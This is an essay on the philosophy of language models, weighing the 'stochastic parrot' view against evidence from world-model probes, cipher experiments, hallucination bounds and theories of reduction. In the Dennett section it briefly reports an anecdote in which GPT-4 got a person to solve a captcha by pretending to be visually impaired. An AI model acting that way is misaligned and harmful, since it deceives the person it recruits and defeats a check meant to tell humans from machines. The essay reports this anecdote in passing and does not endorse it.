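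Harnad, in *Language writ large*, says that ChatGPT doesn't understand, but also that we don't understand how it does what it does. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* defends the opposite view, that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". The two sides could agree about every experiment and still disagree about meaning, which is why the charge of greedy reductionism mostly fails here. Evidence of a skipped level of explanation, such as features and circuits inside a network, won't settle whether meaning requires contact with the world. That evidence could matter to someone who already accepts that meaning comes from relations among concepts, since that theory requires the right relations to exist inside the model.

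Bender and Koller don't rely on a skyhook either. In their account, children get from sounds to meanings through joint attention. A child and an adult attend to the same thing, both know that they are doing so, and the child guesses what the adult is trying to say. They mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German from it. Joint attention is a crane, and they claim that training on text alone lacks it. It remains open whether another crane could do the same job. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) note that models get far more text than a child does but no sight, touch or conversation while they learn. The researchers think it isn't obvious how to weigh these differences.

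### Intent and the reader's mind

The denial of intent is partly about responsibility. In a footnote, Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish communicative intent from steering a model toward a chosen style or topic. They say one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Accountability depends on laws and institutions, so interpretability research could not find it in a network.

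A weaker argument is that the model can't consider a reader because its training data never included sharing thoughts with one. This resembles the redescription fallacy, which also skips the level of the algorithm that the network learned. People wrote most of the training text for readers, and their assumptions about those readers left traces in it.

Researchers have tested whether language models can infer what other people believe, with mixed results. A standard test describes someone who leaves the room while an object is moved, then asks where that person will look for it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report a study in which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children on forty tests of this kind, newly written to rule out memorised answers. But the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tests could make GPT-3.5 fail.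 In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to infer that the person would know what was inside. Other researchers later found that spelling out what transparency implies fixed many such errors, which suggests that the errors often came from missing that implication rather than from an inability to reason about beliefs.

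These are old models, and passing a test about a character's beliefs is not the same as writing with a reader in mind. Still, it takes experiments to find out whether a machine can model someone's state of mind, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" answered that question from a description of the training data. That argument is greedy reductionism even if its conclusion about intent turns out to be right.

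### A model of the world

The third denial is the most clearly empirical. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether models work by representing things or by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up", which is a fair paraphrase of the parrot claim. On Yetman's account, an internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if four conditions hold:

- *R* carries information about *z*.
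- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour related to *z* that survives small changes in circumstances.
- *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The first condition is easy to meet. It requires only that

$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$

where *H* is entropy, or average surprise, so that knowing *z* makes *R* less surprising. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. It represents the streets, because those are what its owner navigates by.

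The best-known experiment on world models uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the position. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on written sequences of moves, until it could predict likely next moves. They then trained a smaller model, called a probe, to interpret the network's internal activity. As Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* recounts, the probe revealed a map of the discs inside the network. Martin Wattenberg, one of the researchers, explained that it is often "easier to have a model of the world than not".

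A probe shows only that the information is present, which is Yetman's first condition. To find out whether the network used this information, researchers altered its activity so that one square of its internal board flipped. The network then predicted a move that was legal on the altered board. That is hard to explain if it was only stitching together sequences it had seen.

Othello-GPT is close to being the octopus, since it was trained only on sequences of moves and formed a model of the board. It disproves the general principle that training on form alone can't produce a model of what lies behind the form. It doesn't prove that a chatbot has a model of coconuts, because messages about coconuts, however many there are, don't determine everything about a coconut the way a sequence of Othello moves determines the position on the board.

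According to Millière and Buckner, however, later studies suggest that the network learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together produce reliable predictions, rather than one consistent procedure for tracking the board. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves to look for a win. But rules about squares are still about the board, so these findings count against a single, consistent world model much more than they support the claim that the network is a stochastic parrot.

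Vafa and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in physics. They trained a model on orbits, and it predicted them well without learning Newton's law. When they adapted it to related problems, it did not apply Newton's mechanics. This result undermines the defenders of language models, who often infer from accurate predictions that a model has learned the underlying law. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions fairly well, although it placed the Earth at the centre. But the result does not show that the model represented nothing, because a model could track where a planet is and how fast it is moving without representing the law that connects them.

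The evidence from models trained on ordinary language is also mixed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used activity in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found that some popular probes of this kind did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so those probes had learned something other than truth.

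Experiments that change the model are more persuasive. David Bau and colleagues found ways to change a fact in a language model, such as which sport an athlete plays, by adjusting particular weights. According to Scientific American, the edited answer carried over to rephrased questions and left facts about other athletes alone. A system that only stored phrases would presumably need a separate correction for each phrasing. This result and Claude's use of Texas to get from Dallas to Austin make it greedy, in Dennett's sense, to flatly deny that language models have "any model of the world." The denial skips the representations inside the network, and for some networks it is false. It is still an open question how much of the world a given chatbot represents, and how coherently.

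### Dennett on comprehension and counterfeit people

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" sounds rather like the parrot claim. It means the ability to do something well without understanding it, as when termites build a mound or a calculator adds. But he thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences. On his view, someone can call a model competent without comprehension in one respect and still ask how much it comprehends in another, a question the parrot label makes sound silly.

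Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating cognition as all or nothing. They criticise "overly simplistic reductionist arguments" about language models but don't use Dennett's term. Van Dijk and colleagues draw on Dennett directly, but for a different idea, that people attribute understanding and intentions to one another because doing so simplifies a complicated mechanism and predicts behaviour. By that standard, denying a model's intentions would be a mistake if attributing them predicted its behaviour better than any other practical method.

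In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which Philosophy Break quotes, Dennett accepted that superintelligent machines were possible in principle but thought the task "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than enthusiasts claimed. In *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (Tufts Now, October 2023), he called large language models "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". He also retold a story about GPT-4 getting a person to solve a captcha by pretending to be visually impaired, and he described this as lying. People don't usually say that parrots lie, but Dennett was telling an anecdote in an interview, not presenting a theory of machine minds.

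Dennett's main concern was with AI systems that pass for human, which he called counterfeit people. In an Atlantic essay excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted to outlaw making them. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published just after his death, he answered "Yawn!" to the idea of conscious machines enslaving humanity, but warned that fakes could destroy trust between people and with it civilisation. Bender, Gebru and colleagues similarly called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line" in ethical AI development, because people would mistake a machine's words for those of someone accountable.

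Dennett doesn't mention stochastic parrots or greedy reductionism in the two interviews. He doesn't seem to have called the parrot claim greedy anywhere else either, so anyone who makes that charge has to argue for it without appealing to his authority.

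## Where explanation by statistics succeeds

Training sometimes explains a language model's behaviour well, and occasionally so well that a mental explanation adds nothing. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that a debunking explanation must meet to make a mental one unnecessary. The first, Competition, is that anyone who accepts the debunking explanation has to reject the mental one. The second, Better Explanation, is that the debunking explanation is better than the mental one, for example because it is simpler.

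### Two conditions for debunking

Showing that a statistical explanation competes with one that cites beliefs or reasoning is harder than it looks. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing her nerve cells, and most people would still say she was thirsty. A critic who thinks matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model must either accept that nerve cells rule them out in people or explain why the cases differ. Explanations that cite the training objective face the same difficulty. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a small logic exercise, so a model trained to predict text may have learned to do some logic.

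The usual argument for a debunking explanation is that it is simpler, because it does without mental states. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and they argue that "it predicts tokens" is uninformative. Someone could say this after seeing any output, and could have said it if the model had written the opposite. They compare it to explaining all human behaviour by matter in motion. The claim that a model passed a false-belief test because it can work out what people believe is riskier, because it implies that the model will pass other tests of the same ability.

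They consider the objection that calling a model a token predictor supports the forecast that it will fail when someone changes the details of a familiar test. They reply that this forecast comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns, which could be true or false of a token predictor. They are right that the phrase "token prediction" doesn't support the forecast by itself. But a researcher can derive a forecast before running the test by adding facts about the training text and an assumption about what a system fitted to that text will do when its predictions are uncertain.

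### Failures forecast from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted how language models would behave from the task they were trained on, next-word prediction (called autoregression here). A system trained to predict internet text ought to be better at producing probable text than improbable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so they ought to have good spatial memory, and in tests they do better than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food.

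One such task is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A model decoding a message has to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$

Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message. The first factor, the probability that a sentence would produce that message, is therefore zero for every other sentence, so the second factor, how ordinary the sentence is, should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give several sentences a first factor above zero, and the second factor will then bias it toward the most ordinary of them.

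To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. Some of its mistakes were fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with the rarely used shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

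McCoy, Yao and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to five models and found robust evidence of the predicted effects across eleven tasks.

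These forecasts are a good answer to the complaint about uninformative explanations, because they specified which of two conditions would be harder and could have been wrong. They also skip a level without much harm. McCoy and colleagues say they are working at Marr's computational level and do not claim that a model really multiplies the two factors. They claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Dennett's condition is that skipping a level is a fault only if it misdescribes something, so the skip is acceptable here.

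One sentence in the 2023 version goes further, recommending that we view a model as a statistical next-word predictor that people use to solve maths problems, and not as a "math problem solver". The experiments don't support treating these descriptions as alternatives. GPT-4 could hardly have decoded half of the probable sentences just by guessing likely English, so it must have been using the cipher as well.

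### Reasoning models

Later in 2024, the same team repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The performance gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned when the team made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

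Accuracy can't reveal any such effect in a model that makes no mistakes, so the number of reasoning tokens o1 used is a useful second measure. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may favour chains of thought that lead to plausible answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an informal trial that fits this suggestion. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but kept questioning its answer because it "does not make sense in English". It failed to *encode* a message, although its intermediate steps were right. An encoded message is always improbable text, so this failure is expected if the suggestion is correct, but a single query is very weak evidence.

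Models have since become much better at rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 possible shifts on seven-letter words. Given only a short description of the task and a request to reason step by step, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 98.4%, and GPT-4o scored 79.5%. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the experiment doesn't test improbable answers. The o1 study seems to be the latest direct repeat of the test with improbable answers, and it would be a mistake to treat its numbers as describing current models.

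Reasoning models have shown a related effect. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles altered to make them trivial. All the models did significantly worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, in most cases because of memorised web text. The paper concludes that models mimic their training data "rather than performing true reasoning". That is too strong, because a pull toward familiar answers explains the errors but not the successes. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), o3 solved 59.7% of 149 puzzles that also resembled familiar ones, while GPT-4o, which doesn't produce a long chain of thought before answering, solved 29.5%.

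All these studies compare tasks that happen to be common with tasks that happen to be rare, and the tasks may differ in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this problem by planting artificial tasks in the pretraining data at chosen frequencies. Larger models learned the rare tasks and smaller ones did not. So frequency matters, but the statistics of the text alone do not predict what a model will learn, because models of different sizes learned different things from the same mixture.

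### A lower bound on false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical forecast about hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the resulting classifier can't separate true statements from false ones, the model must generate false ones, at a rate of at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

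$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \dfrac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \dfrac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$

Here err is the rate of false answers and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples whose question appears with an answer only once in the data. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and is zero if the model gives high-probability answers exactly as often as they occur in the training distribution.

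The theorem makes some strong assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The model faces questions from the same distribution as the training questions.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.2. Subtracting the next two terms, about 0.005 and 0.015, leaves 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand there is no guaranteed minimum.

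Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they help estimate how often it will be asked about facts it has never seen. Alan Turing's estimate is that the share of items that appear once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. A calibrated model can only guess at these birthdays, but it still answers about as often as the training text would.

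This explanation leaves out nearly everything about how a model works, but it predicts roughly how often a model will be wrong and on which facts. It doesn't support the claim that models *only* predict the next token. Kalai and colleagues say their argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of language, not only to next-word predictors. The explanation is also compatible with the view that a model knows Einstein's birthday, which appears so often in the data that large models seldom get it wrong.

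The main objection is that the bound may not apply to the chatbots people use, because it depends on calibration, which pretraining encourages and post-training can destroy. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They attribute the persistence of hallucinations to benchmarks instead, since most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. A developer who wants high scores therefore has a reason to train a model to guess, even when the chance of being right is one in 365.

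The assumptions about the data are also restrictive. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that an earlier version of the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also needs a calibrated model and assumptions about the training distribution. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of this earlier bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless there is a further assumption about the probabilities of those statements. The 2025 bound gets tighter as the data grow, but it still requires answers without a pattern, such as birthdays, so it doesn't suit the many facts that a model could infer from others.

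Some false answers need a different explanation. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and conclude that R1 is the better model for this task. On that assumption, the difference lies in the steps each model carries out, which an account of the training statistics would omit.

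### Reports of experience

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that a debunking explanation may well succeed against a model's descriptions of its own experience. People have written a great deal about pain, joy and loneliness, so a model trained to predict their writing will be able to produce similar sentences about itself. Grzankowski and colleagues think this plausibly explains the reports completely, and that it competes with the explanation that the model is conscious.

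Explaining a model's output by its training competes with explaining it by consciousness, but not with explaining it by reasoning. A model that reliably gets new logic problems right has done the work those problems require, whatever else one says about it. But a model can write "I am in pain" without anything being in pain, because the training objective rewards correctly continuing a human text and doesn't require the experience the text describes.

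Bayes' rule also shows what follows from the concession. If *C* is the hypothesis that the model is conscious and *R* is its report, then

$\dfrac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \dfrac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)} \times \dfrac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$

If training on human text would produce the report whether or not the model is conscious, the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the model was conscious should still think so after reading the report. An alarm that rings at nine every night is not evidence for or against a fire. The same applies to a model's denial of consciousness, if its developers trained it to give one.

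A critic who wants to show that a model is not conscious needs a further premise, such as that only embodied beings can have experiences. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this premise and note that cognitive scientists still disagree about it. They think consciousness plausibly requires more than current systems have. But that is a separate judgment about what models are like, and the origin of the reports doesn't support it.

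The explanation is fairly weak as a forecast. It implies that models trained on human text will be able to describe experiences in human terms, which is unsurprising, and that a model trained on text without such descriptions should not produce them. It also leaves open what happens inside the model when it writes the report. If researchers found that the reports depended on internal states like those behind human reports, the two explanations might no longer compete. The reports could then regain some value as evidence, but only because of what the researchers had learned about the mechanism.

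### Bickle's ruthless reductionism

The philosopher John Bickle defends skipping levels on principle. He calls his position ruthless reductionism and takes the neuroscience of memory as his model. *Reduction II*, a set of UCSD course slides, contrasts his position with the view that a reduction must go down one level at a time. On Bickle's account, neuroscientists can go straight from molecules to behaviour, and psychological concepts are useful guides for research but will eventually become redundant.

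Bickle bases this on laboratory practice. In *Reducing mind to molecular pathways* (2006), he writes that experimenters intervene directly on the molecular components of a pathway inside neurons, then measure the animal's behaviour with tests that psychologists accept as measures of memory, attention or perception. His example is social recognition memory, which is mammals' memory for other individuals. In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (2021), he discusses CREB, a protein that experiments have linked to the consolidation of memories, which makes them lasting, and to their allocation to particular neurons.

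These experiments support skipping levels in practice. If changing a molecule reliably changes what an animal remembers, we can accept that the molecule matters without first explaining every level in between. Bickle's stronger claim, that only the molecular account really explains the memory, doesn't follow.

The main reply comes from philosophers who think that neuroscience explains by describing mechanisms, meaning parts whose organisation produces the phenomenon. They claim the CREB research as a success for their own view. They argue that the molecule contributes to memory through its place in a neuron, and the neuron through its place in a larger circuit, so an explanation that mentions only the molecule is incomplete. Couch (2023), in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*, argues that mechanisms are nonreductive. Bayne and Fernández (2005), in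 *Resisting ruthless reductionism*, also object that Bickle does not take seriously multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. For example, an octopus and a person might both be in pain. If that idea is right, describing one set of molecules can't show what all the cases have in common.

Bickle's own experiments also use the level he expects to disappear. Without a behavioural test, an experimenter would know that a molecule had changed but not that the change had affected memory rather than smell or fear. Experiments on language models need behavioural tests for the same reason. When David Bau and colleagues edited a model's weights, they intervened at the lowest level, much as Bickle recommends, but only the model's answers to questions could show that they had changed a fact and not just a phrase.
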